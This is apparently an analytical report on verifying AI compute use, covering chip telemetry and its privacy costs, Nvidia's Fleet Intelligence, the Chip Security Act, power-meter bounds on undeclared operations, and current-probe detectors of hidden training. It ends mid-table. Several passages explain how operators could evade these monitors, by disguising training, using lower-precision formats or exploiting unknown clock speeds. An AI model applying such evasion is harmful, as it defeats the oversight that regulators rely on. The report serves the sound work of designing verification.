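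The memory test uses hardly any extra power and barely slows a model that fits in the remaining space. However, it fills only three-quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes, and the rest might still be enough for a secret training run. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser data, or 6.4 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters. The 20 gigabytes left on each of 800 H100s total 16 terabytes. Training in so little memory would probably be slower, but the memory test alone could not rule it out.

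The four tests also do not count operations or identify the kind of work, because a late answer shows only that a GPU was busy. Rahman and Tajdari describe the study as detecting training, but the language models in its experiments were only doing inference. Monfared and colleagues did not set a limit on how late an answer could be, or measure how often the tests would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. They present the results as statistical indicators, not proof.

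The verifier also can't be certain which GPU responded. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on small rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic, which vary between GPU models but not between two GPUs of the same model. They accept that an operator could pass a challenge to another GPU of the same model. This would be harder for a regulator to accept, because the operator might never have declared the other GPU.

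The tests may be more useful as a check on a signed meter than as a replacement for one. If a meter shows that a chip is idle but the chip's answers keep arriving late, inspectors would have good reason to include that machine in their next sample.

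## What chip owners are asked to accept

The checks described so far protect a verifier from a dishonest operator, but they also give honest operators reason to worry. Readings that can expose a hidden training run may also expose trade secrets, and a circuit that reports to a regulator might do other things the owner never agreed to.

### What the readings give away

Rahman and Tajdari call the nine NVML signals "privacy-preserving" because they record physical effects such as power and temperature, not a model's weights, training data or settings. That is a fair description of the readings, but the experiments measured how well the readings reveal training, not what else someone could work out from them.

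The readings can reveal, among other things, the model's design. The best programs in the MIT challenge could usually identify a job's neural-network design from a minute of similar readings. Those programs had about nine readings a second, so one a second would probably reveal less. A truly new design would not match any that the programs had learned.

Coarse readings from a whole company would say a lot about its business. They would show when a large training run began, how often it crashed and when it ended. They would also give a rough figure for its total computation, and from that a rival could estimate the size of an unannounced model. If *C* is the number of model operations and *k* is the number of training tokens per parameter, the usual formula for a dense model gives

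parameters = √(*C* / 6*k*)

The 90-day run in the earlier example took 3.1 × 10^25 operations. From that total, a rival who correctly guessed 32 tokens per parameter would calculate the model's true size, 400 billion parameters. A guess of 128, four times too high, would still give 200 billion, half the true size. A European regulator is entitled to an estimate of the total number of operations anyway, but a competitor is not.

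Users' text is probably safe at this sampling rate, because a busy inference chip handles many people's requests each second. Finer counters reveal more about the model, including its approximate size in WAVE, so Nvidia switches them off in confidential mode.

Fast recordings of a chip's physical signals can reveal the most. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used such signals to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text from mixture-of-experts models. In these models, which subnetworks run depends on the token, so knowing which ones ran gives a clue to the text. An operator would therefore have good reason to object to unlimited recording, although these studies don't prove that a probe on a power cable could extract a frontier model.

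A verifier may not need such detailed recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times a second. Their detector lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 readings a second, though that is still far more than one a second.

Calling NVML "privacy-preserving" is therefore reasonable if it means that the readings contain no weights or text, but misleading if it suggests that they reveal nothing valuable. O'Gara and colleagues add that readings from a military data centre would be especially sensitive, and that leaks, or even the fear of leaks, could push developers to race harder to stay ahead of competitors.

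### Sending less

One remedy is to analyse the readings on the chip and send only the result. Taking nine readings a second from each of 20,000 chips would produce about 15.6 billion numbers a day. Sending one signed operation count per chip would reduce that to 20,000 numbers. The receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose could reduce these further, to a single statement for each model.

Short reports also limit how much data a hidden circuit could leak. If each daily count is eight bytes long, the whole site would send 160 kilobytes a day. Even if a malicious chip maker used every bit to leak a model with 400 billion 16-bit parameters, the transfer would take over 13,000 years. At four bytes per reading, the full telemetry stream could leak the same model in about 13 days. A fixed, short report would therefore address much of a state's fear that a foreign meter is a spying device, as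 long as the meter had no other way to send data.

The disadvantage for the verifier is that an on-chip classifier gives inspectors only a yes or a no, with no recording to examine if it raises an alarm. The classifier is also hard to agree on, because the verifier wants to keep it secret to make evasion harder, while the owner wants to inspect everything that runs on its machines. They might compromise by publishing the code that collects and sends the data and keeping only the classifier's fitted values secret. If reports had a fixed length, the owner would at least know the maximum amount of information the classifier could reveal.

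Delaying and aggregating reports can hide other details. A monthly total for a whole site would conceal crashes and the exact start of a run, but it also wouldn't show inspectors which chips to examine. The acceptable delay depends on the rule. The 10,000-chip run in the earlier example passed 10^25 model operations after 29 days, so a quarterly report could support a fine but might arrive too late to stop the run.

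A neutral third party could hold the detailed readings and release them only in a dispute. This could work within one country, where both sides might accept an auditor or a court. Between states, Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find a third party that all the major powers trusted. O'Gara and colleagues point out that any agency with this much information would attract hackers and might misuse its power. An operator could instead keep its own readings and give the verifier a hash of them each day. If the verifier later asked for a particular week's readings, the hashes would show whether the operator had changed them since, but not whether they were true originally.

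O'Gara and colleagues would monitor only the highest-risk hardware, which would exempt gaming GPUs. Ideally, they would let data leave a chip only with the owner's knowledge and consent. They also want legal limits on what officials may see and do, with reviews at least once a year. They suggest that the chip could enforce the rule itself, so that it needs to report much less. That protects trade secrets well, but it allows the chip to block its owner's work.

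### Back doors and kill switches

A back door is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Some of the meters described earlier come close to a kill switch by design, since the chip stops working when its licence runs out.

Governments have tried to build access into hardware before. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have let government agencies listen to encrypted calls once they had established their authority to do so. According to O'Gara and colleagues, concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted.

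AI chips now face similar suspicions. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and remote shutdown. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported the company's denial. As of early December 2026, the regulator does not appear to have published proof.

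In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company's argument that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", because hackers could use it too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia called such features permanent flaws.

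This argument is strong against secret access and remote shutdown but weaker against a published meter that can only send a number, although any added circuit can have flaws. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since a foreign buyer who merely suspects a tracker may choose another supplier. That risk now matters less in China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026.

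### From optional software to a condition of sale

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres. The company described the service as optional, installed by the customer and unable to change how a GPU works. It also repeated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, collects readings such as utilisation, memory bandwidth, power and temperature, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting.

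Owners have some protection. Nvidia publishes the code of the program that runs on their servers, so owners can check what it sends, and Nvidia's *Usage* page gives a command for withdrawing a machine from the service. The software also can't switch a chip off, so Nvidia could not disable a smuggled GPU even if the software revealed that it was in China (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*).

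Nvidia made the service less optional in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to join to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a single very large training cluster.

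This does not contradict Nvidia's earlier statement, which denied tracking *hardware*. But a voluntary tool became compulsory for some customers within a year, and an owner could reasonably expect the same to happen with a workload meter.

Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as checking identity, location and health, not as counting operations or separating training from inference, so it is not yet a workload meter. But it already has access to much of the data a meter would need. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* says the software takes recurring readings from DCGM, the tool whose tensor-core counter can yield an operation count. One of Nvidia's example configurations leaves out the profiling counters and collects data every two minutes, which is far too slow for a classifier that needs a reading every second. Different settings might make the data more useful to a regulator.

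The readings would also need better protection before a regulator could rely on them. The software runs on the owner's server, and the signed checks it performs cover the GPU's identity, firmware and configuration. Nvidia offers those checks only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, and an H100 can join the service without them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require advanced American chips sent abroad to be tracked. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the bill was introduced in the Senate in May 2025 and did not specify exactly how makers should track their chips. One option is to time a chip's replies to servers in known places. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says it would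 also require chip makers to report credible signs of smuggling and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

In early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers without endorsing them.

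According to Eastland, the Act would require a way to track a chip's location or monitor an owner's inventory. Neither would reveal what the chip was computing. The required study of safeguards against misuse might eventually recommend measuring workloads, but the Act's supporters are mainly concerned with smuggling. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the problem as chips sold legally abroad that later reach prohibited users in China.

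An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's mandate for neoclouds makes that objection harder to sustain against location tracking. Tracking could also protect some sales. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the United States could reliably locate its chips, it would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers use as transit points.

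### Open designs and shared control

Researchers who favour metering mostly accept that nobody should have to trust a secret circuit, which is one reason to make the guarantee processor open source. Petrie and colleagues add that the chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between could control the processor's rules. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips should accept only updates that several countries have approved. They propose publishing only the monitoring mechanism, because chip designers may fear for their trade secrets.

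In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the tamper response, which can permanently disable a chip, would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But to keep security fixes current, the guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months, for example, and block the chip if none arrived. Anyone able to withhold updates could therefore still stop the chips within three months.

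Sharing control only partly solves this. If every state had to approve each update, none could impose a rule on the others, but any one could halt the chips by refusing to sign. If a majority were enough, no single state could halt the chips, but a majority could act against a chip owner's own government. A longer interval between updates would give the states more time to negotiate, but security flaws could stay open longer. For a device that only measures, it would be simpler to let the chip keep running and have the meter report that its firmware was out of date.

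### What it would cost

Monitoring software costs little and uses few computing resources. Nvidia, for example, offers Fleet Intelligence for free and says the program on each server should use less than 500 megabytes of memory and under 1% of the main processor's capacity.

Nobody appears to have published a firm price for metering hardware. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that owners would tolerate cost increases of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% if there were high-level support. For a $1 billion data centre, those increases would be $10 million to $20 million, $50 million and $200 million.

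Some versions of their own design might exceed the middle figure. If encrypting memory traffic took 11% of an H100's computing power, as they estimated, an owner would need about 12% more chips to do the same work. O'Gara and colleagues think security features might add only a small percentage to the price of a leading chip, because these chips are already expensive.

Owners would also lose some freedom in how they run their sites. A sealed enclosure can stop engineers from repairing a failed part. Sensors outside the chip avoid that problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp say these sensors require physical access to the machines and probably continuous monitoring on site. Many developers are trying to isolate their clusters from outside networks to protect their models, and a meter that must always be online would undermine that isolation. Fleet Intelligence can already save its readings to files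 without a network connection, so an isolated site could hand over the files on a disk.

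## How tightly a power meter can bound the count

A verifier who does not trust a chip's own count could measure the chip's electricity use with a meter that the operator cannot alter. Every operation takes energy, so secret work should raise the reading. Baker and colleagues suggested converting power into operations by multiplying it by the chip's energy efficiency. They warned that this efficiency is hard to determine because it depends on the workload, temperature, clock speed and wear on the chip. Kimpson and colleagues have since calculated how much undeclared computation that uncertainty could hide. For one Nvidia A100, in the worst case, it could hide more than the chip's whole capacity in the declared number format.

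### Why one reading fits many workloads

The calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power a chip draws whether or not it is computing, for example through electrical leakage. Energy per operation is usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip that performs a trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each therefore uses 1 watt on top of its overhead.

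Suppose a meter reads 260 watts and the operator declares 100 trillion operations a second. If each operation takes 2 pJ and the overhead is 60 watts, the declared work accounts for the whole reading. But if each declared operation takes only 1.1 pJ, the declared work uses 110 watts, which leaves 90 watts for something else. If undeclared operations take 0.51 pJ each, that would be enough for about 176 trillion of them a second, more than the operator declared.

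### What sets the energy per operation

Kimpson and colleagues treat the energy per operation as the product of four factors. To measure the first three, they ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 versions, which varied the number format (five options), the kind of data (six), and whether the data stayed on the chip or was fetched from main memory each time.

| Factor | Highest energy ÷ lowest energy |
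| --- | --- |
| Number format, from fp32 to int8 | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 |
| Distance the data travels | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate, not a measurement) |

The measured extremes were 0.786 pJ for int8 multiplications of zeros and 19.5 pJ for fp32 multiplications of the data that used the most energy. If the verifier can confirm by some other means that the declared work ran in fp16, the range narrows to 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The rest of the calculation assumes the verifier can confirm this.

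The values matter because a circuit uses energy when its bits switch between 0 and 1. A matrix of zeros causes very little switching, while a checkerboard of opposite bit patterns flips every bit of the input at every step. Ordinary random numbers took about as much energy as the checkerboard. Realistic data is therefore near the top of the range, and an operator whose data took unusually little energy to process would have energy left over.

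Others had already found large effects of this kind. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reported that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when only the values in a 64-bit matrix multiplication changed. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the multiplication in that test also ran about 4% slower with random matrices than with fixed ones, so each operation took roughly 74% more energy. The 2026 paper also cites a 2024 study that found power changes approaching 40%.

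The distance factor is small because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. It would probably be larger for work limited by memory speed, such as generating text, and may also be larger on newer chips. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that moving data accounted for 17.9% of the energy of a standard matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B200. They rewrote the program to cut this to 12.6%, which reduced the total energy by 5.5% for the same arithmetic.

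Liu and colleagues also tested how well a single fixed energy per operation could predict the energy use of real programs on the B200. The predictions were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at worst. Their own model reduced the average error to 0.69%, but it requires the chip's counts of data transfers and other events. A verifier who uses a power meter because the chip's counters are untrustworthy could not rely on those counts.

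### Energy and time as limits

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of undeclared computation that the energy reading cannot rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity. Capacity is the number of operations the chip could complete over the same period at its published peak rate in the declared format. The declared work is a share *h* of that capacity.

The first limit on undeclared work is energy:

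1. The verifier knows only that a declared operation takes between *r*<sub>low</sub> and *r*<sub>high</sub>, and that overhead is within some range. An honest operator's reading could be as high as the top of both ranges allows, so the verifier can't object to any reading up to that level.
2. In the worst case, the declared work really takes *r*<sub>low</sub> per operation and the overhead is at the bottom of its range. The operator can spend the difference on undeclared work.
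3. Each undeclared operation takes at least some minimum energy, *r*<sub>u</sub>, so dividing the spare energy by *r*<sub>u</sub> gives the largest possible number of undeclared operations.

As a share of capacity, the energy limit is

*s* × *h* + *b*

where *s* = (*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) / *r*<sub>u</sub>, and *b* is the width of the overhead range in watts divided by (*r*<sub>u</sub> × the peak rate). The term *s* × *h* grows with the amount of declared work, because uncertainty about each declared operation adds up. The term *b* is there even if the operator declares nothing.

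The second limit is machine time. Declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the period, which leaves 1 − *h* for anything else. The undeclared work may use a faster number format. If the chip's peak rate in that format is γ times its peak in the declared one, the time limit is

γ × (1 − *h*)

Undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. The energy limit rises with *h* and the time limit falls, and the operator chooses *h*. The worst case for the verifier is therefore where the two are equal:

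*h*\* = (γ − *b*) / (*s* + γ)

β\* = γ(*s* + *b*) / (*s* + γ)

### The worst case for an A100

| Input | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per declared operation | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | fp16 multiplications with the cheapest and most demanding data |
| Minimum energy per undeclared operation | 0.51 pJ | int8 multiplications of zeros |
| Overhead | 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a range of 41.2 | 25 readings of an idle chip, widened by 5% each way |
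| Peak rate in the declared format | 312 trillion operations a second | Nvidia's specification for fp16 |
| γ | 2 | int8 peak of 624 trillion ÷ fp16 peak of 312 trillion |

Kimpson and colleagues derived the minimum of 0.51 pJ by measuring how the energy used in ten seconds increased as they added int8 multiplications. Each extra operation took 0.53 pJ, and 0.51 pJ is the lower end of the statistical margin of error. Dividing the chip's total energy by its total operations would have given about 0.26 pJ more, because that figure includes power the chip draws anyway. An undeclared operation does not add to that power, so the lower figure is the right one for a security estimate.

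The idle readings varied so much because the chips were in different states. A cold chip with no program loaded drew 62.9 watts, while one that had just finished a heavy calculation drew 96.2 watts, falling to 76.5 within a few more measurements. Kimpson and colleagues kept the 96.2-watt peak because an operator could put a chip in that state and a meter would not show it.

With these inputs:

*s* = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

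*b* = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

*h*\* = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42

β\* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

An operator who declares 42% of capacity is declaring about 131 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the uncertainty of 1.09 pJ per operation amounts to 143 watts, and the overhead range raises this to 184 watts. At 0.51 pJ each, 184 watts could power about 361 trillion undeclared int8 operations a second, nearly three times the declared number. This rate is 1.16 times the fp16 peak, but the chip could just fit the operations into the remaining 58% of its time because it runs int8 twice as fast as fp16.

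A declared utilisation of 42% is also within the usual range for language-model training, although an operator training a real model could not fill all of the other 58% with undeclared work at peak speed. The A100 in the tests didn't reach its published speeds, and with the speeds it did reach, γ falls to 1.25 and the worst case to 0.91.

The figure of 1.16 is also pessimistic because it combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy undeclared work, and nobody has shown that one chip can achieve all three at once. Kimpson and colleagues showed by experiment that the true worst case is at least 0.41, which would still be a serious gap in any compute limit.

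### What would lower the bound

The worst case falls if the verifier can narrow any of the ranges. Kimpson and colleagues add one improvement at a time, so each figure below also reflects the improvements listed before it.

| Step | What changes | β\* | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the meter and confirm the declared format | Starting point | 1.16 | Verifier capability, if a separate check of the format exists |
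| Observe the clock speed and where the data is stored | Removes the voltage and distance factors | No figure | Nobody can do this today |
| Rerun the declared work | Uncertainty per declared operation falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | Verifier capability, but it depends on knowing the clock speed |
| Assume the undeclared work is like a real language model | Minimum energy rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | Assumption |
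| Assume the chip is busy throughout | Overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 | Assumption |

Rerunning the declared work with its original data on the verifier's own hardware would show how much energy it takes there, but this barely helps unless the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chip. A chip running at a slower clock can use a lower voltage, which reduces the energy per operation, so the operator's chip might have used much less energy than the verifier's. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the worst case would stay at about 1 if the clock speed were unknown.

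They suggest that the chip could sign its own clock readings, the data centre could lock its clocks at a fixed speed, or an antenna near the rack could pick up the clock's radio emissions. None of these is ready to deploy for this purpose. Signed clock readings would also bring back the need to trust the chip.

Kimpson and colleagues also measured the declared work only at clock speeds between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz, because the computing service they used did not let them set the clock. *EnergAIzer* (2026) estimated an A100's power over a wider range, from 510 to 1,410 MHz. Liu and colleagues report that voltage on modern GPUs rises steeply near the top speed, so slowing a chip slightly could save a disproportionate amount of energy. An operator free to choose the clock speed might therefore have a wider range to exploit than the one the 1.16 figure is based on.

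Re-execution is becoming more practical. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can replay a training step on a different kind of processor and get the same result, bit for bit. This would help a verifier confirm that a declared step happened, but the verifier would still need the same model of GPU as the operator to measure the step's energy.

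GPUs of the same model differ slightly. The table allows 0.05 pJ for this, an assumption based on three further A100s whose results agreed to within 2% to 3%. Larger samples suggest more variation. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), a study of five large computing centres, found that the speed of supposedly identical GPUs varied by 8% on average and 22% at most. *PACER* (2026) attributes such variation to manufacturing, changing surroundings and each GPU's power management. The 8% figure is for speed, not energy per operation, but if energy per operation varied as much, the worst case after re-execution would be about 0.5 instead of 0.34.

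The next step has the largest effect and the weakest justification. Multiplying zeros takes little energy but is useless, so Kimpson and colleagues measured something closer to real AI work by running text through one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, with most of the arithmetic in int8. Each extra operation took 2.54 pJ in one version of the test and 3.21 pJ in another. They used 2.53 pJ as the minimum but did not claim that all useful work takes at least this much.

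That minimum is high, above even the most demanding fp16 multiplications in the declared range, although int8 arithmetic normally uses much less energy. The layer includes fp16 attention and other steps besides plain multiplication, and an operator with better software could probably run it more efficiently. If useful undeclared work took 1 pJ per operation, the 0.071 in the table would become about 0.18. The test also resembled inference more than training, and most compute thresholds cover training.

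The final step is more reasonable because, if the chip is busy with declared or undeclared work for the whole period, it can't be in the cold state that gave the lowest reading. Most of the remaining 0.059 still comes from overhead, and a trusted way to measure overhead directly would reduce the total to 0.030.

A verifier cannot currently achieve any of the figures from 0.34 down, because nobody can observe the clock. The two assumptions could still apply without re-execution, and the same formula would then give about 0.39. That is much better than 1.16, but it depends entirely on the operator's secret work using as much energy as assumed.

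### Training in smaller number formats

Kimpson and colleagues also consider an operator whose undeclared work must run in fp16. That restriction would reduce γ to 1 and raise the minimum energy to 0.76 pJ, which lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 after re-execution. They call this a reasonable assumption for someone secretly training a frontier model, because they do not consider int8 pretraining a viable way to do it.

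That was already doubtful when they wrote it. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters in an 8-bit integer format with almost no loss of quality, and Donaghy and colleagues used int8 from the start of their model's pretraining. Those models are small, but Nvidia pretrained a large one, Nemotron 3 Ultra, mainly in a 4-bit floating-point format. In three comparisons described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the model's training error was on average within 0.4% of what it would have been with 16-bit numbers.

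The A100 has no hardware for that 4-bit format, but newer chips do. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) lists peak rates for Nvidia's B200 of 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 7,000 trillion at 4 bits, so γ could be 3.1. For the Rubin generation, the corresponding figures are 4,000 and 35,000 trillion, so γ could be almost 9. If those chips had the same energy ranges as the A100, the worst case would be about 1.4 for a B200 and 1.9 for Rubin. Nobody has published the energy measurements needed to calculate the real figures, which could be higher if 4-bit operations use less energy.

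### Measuring a whole site

Kimpson and colleagues took all their measurements on A100s, using the energy counter on the chip. That is acceptable for a laboratory test with an honest operator, but an outside meter is supposed to replace this kind of reading. The 5% margin of error they applied comes from Nvidia's documentation for much older GPUs, because Nvidia publishes none for this counter. A meter on the power cable would also record losses in power conversion and perhaps cooling, which would widen the overhead range and raise β.

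Baker and colleagues describe a choice between precision and cost. Measuring each chip separately might require engineers to redesign servers to fit a device between every chip and its power supply. A few ordinary electricity meters could measure a whole data centre, but the verifier would then have to subtract the power used by other processors, network equipment and cooling, each with its own uncertainty.

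Experiments with outside sensors have not filled this gap. Kimpson clamped a probe to a single H200, but the probe measured current, not energy. Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of data-centre power did not estimate how much computation took place.

The β formula has no version for many chips either. Each chip has its own spare time, and the operator decides how to spread the declared work among the chips, so the worst case for a site depends on a choice the verifier does not control.

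The site with 20,000 H100s described earlier has a peak capacity of about 6.2 × 10^26 operations a year. If the best figure, 0.059, applied to every chip, the verifier could not rule out roughly 3.7 × 10^25 undeclared operations a year, more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25. This worst case occurs when the declared work fills about 97% of capacity, which no real training run does. But most of the 0.059 is overhead that does not depend on the amount of declared work, so at a declared utilisation of 40% the limit would still be almost 3 × 10^25.

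Small errors in measuring power have similar consequences. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so this one would draw about 20. A 1% error is 200 kilowatts, which over a year is enough for 1.2 × 10^25 operations at 0.51 pJ each, or 2.5 × 10^24 at 2.53 pJ, a quarter of the threshold.

To rule out an undeclared run of 10^25 operations within a year at this site, the verifier would need a β below 0.016. A β of 0.059 would be low enough only at sites with fewer than about 5,400 H100s, and a β of 1.16 only at sites with fewer than about 280. For a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, a β of 0.059 would be low enough at the 20,000-chip site but not at one with 100,000 chips.

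## Comparing outside measurements with the declared work

Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a total energy reading puts only a loose limit on undeclared work. But a chip's power also rises and falls as it moves through a job, and a sensor that takes many readings a second can record that pattern. In three studies from the autumn of 2026, researchers tested whether a verifier could use the pattern to catch hidden training. These tests show what kind of work a chip is doing but don't measure how many operations it performs.

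### Two questions to ask of a signal

A verifier can test whether a signal looks like training or whether it looks like the work the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart treat the first test as the default. For this test, the verifier records signals from its own chips while they run many kinds of job, trains a classifier on the recordings, and applies it to signals from the operator's chips.

Scher and Thiergart expected this approach to be fragile between states. The operator can run any code it likes, and it may use model designs, software or even chips that were absent from the classifier's training data. If training typically kept chips 40% busy and inference 20%, an operator could slow its training until the chips were only 20% busy. The run would take twice as long, but a determined government might accept that.

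Inspectors first make a reference recording of the signal while the chips do permitted work, such as running a particular model for users. The operator gives them temporary access to its code during the recording so they can check what the chips are doing. After that, the inspectors need only the signal. If it differs too much from the reference recording, they ask to see the code again.

This should expose less than permanent access to the code, because a chip's signal probably depends little on the subject of the text it processes. Inspectors could record a model answering questions about sport, and the operator could later use the same model for national security work without showing them that text. The inspectors would still learn a lot during their visit, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live on site for a time, with limits on their contact with home.

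Baker and colleagues would instead make the recordings on the verifier's own hardware. The operator then does not control the recording, but a signal recorded on the verifier's chips has to match signals from different chips.

### Looking for training with a current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp investigated the first question with the current probe described earlier, a Rogowski coil that senses changes in the current supplied to one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each used for inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

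Their classifier has the same two stages as Rahman and Tajdari's deployed version and also ignores the signal's absolute strength. It uses 30 features of the signal, mostly its frequencies. It was 97% accurate on models it had not seen.

Every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, because the researchers had arranged the jobs that way. Large runs may update less often. Scher and Thiergart estimate that Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds per training step, so roughly a fifth of five-second recordings would have missed the update. A verifier could avoid this by recording for longer.

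Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The table shows how often the classifier recognised these as training. The ranges reflect differences among the 17 models.

| Disguise | Classifier fitted only to ordinary work | Classifier also fitted to the other three disguises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| Hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
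| Hardest disguise, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

If the classifier labels a recording as inference but it contains the brief, deep dip in power that an optimiser update causes, the added rule changes the label to training. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule so that it relabelled none of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings, though an unfamiliar program with a similar dip might still trigger it. They also designed the rule for this disguise, so the 98% may not hold for one designed to evade the rule.

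The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, depending on the strategy and the model. A run that normally takes 90 days would take between about four and almost ten months.

Kimpson later found evidence of the fragility that Scher and Thiergart had predicted. Kimpson fitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published recordings, then applied both to new recordings from the same model of GPU. The version fitted only to ordinary work missed one hidden training run completely. The version fitted to both ordinary work and disguises caught that run but labelled all ordinary prefill as training. Some of these errors may have come from differences in equipment, since Kimpson reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings. Still, a verifier using either version would not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

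### A model that has never seen training

Kimpson's main experiment tested the second question. It used 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200, sampled about 200,000 times a second. The AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters, and the declared work was decode, prefill and idling.

The detector is an isolation forest, a model fitted only to normal examples, so it needs no examples of training or of disguises. Software cuts the recordings into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers. The forest splits the declared windows at random into smaller and smaller groups. An unusual window gets a high score because it takes fewer splits to separate from the rest.

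The reference recording has two parts. Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 windows of declared work (about 57 minutes) and used another 340 windows from a different day to set the threshold, which is the score that only 5% of them exceed. When the monitor is running, a new window starts every second, and an alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

With a complete reference recording, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for every type of disguised training. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings in which training episodes lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes were hidden in declared inference. It caught all 188 complete episodes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, probably left over from the previous episode. For the other 141, the median delay was three seconds.

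The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for about 95% of that time, including when the alarm went off. It raised no alarms in the 28 minutes of decode, but that test is too short to rule out a true rate of around six an hour. The test day included no declared prefill. The false-alarm rate on a busy inference chip is therefore still very uncertain.

Even if each chip raised only one alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 20,000 chips would have about 2,300 alarms an hour. As with telemetry, the verifier would have to focus on alarms that persisted or appeared on many connected chips.

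Kimpson also fitted a classifier to examples of training on the same GPU. Like the isolation forest, it caught all 188 episodes. The classifier raised three alarms on declared decode and the forest raised none, but half an hour is too short for a reliable comparison. The forest's clearer advantage is that the verifier can build it without collecting examples of training.

The signal from decode was fairly stable over the five days of recording. The detector flagged only 5 of 850 windows, and each was the first in its run. It did much worse in a separate test that used about four minutes of one run as the reference, flagging 11% of decode windows from the rest of that run and 29% from other days. Inspectors would therefore probably have to record each job on several days.

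### Loud and silent failures

The detector depends on the reference recording, which inspectors make on a machine the operator controls. Kimpson tested what happens when the recording is incomplete.

| Reference recording | Declared work | Hidden training | Type of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | One alarm | All 188 episodes caught | None |
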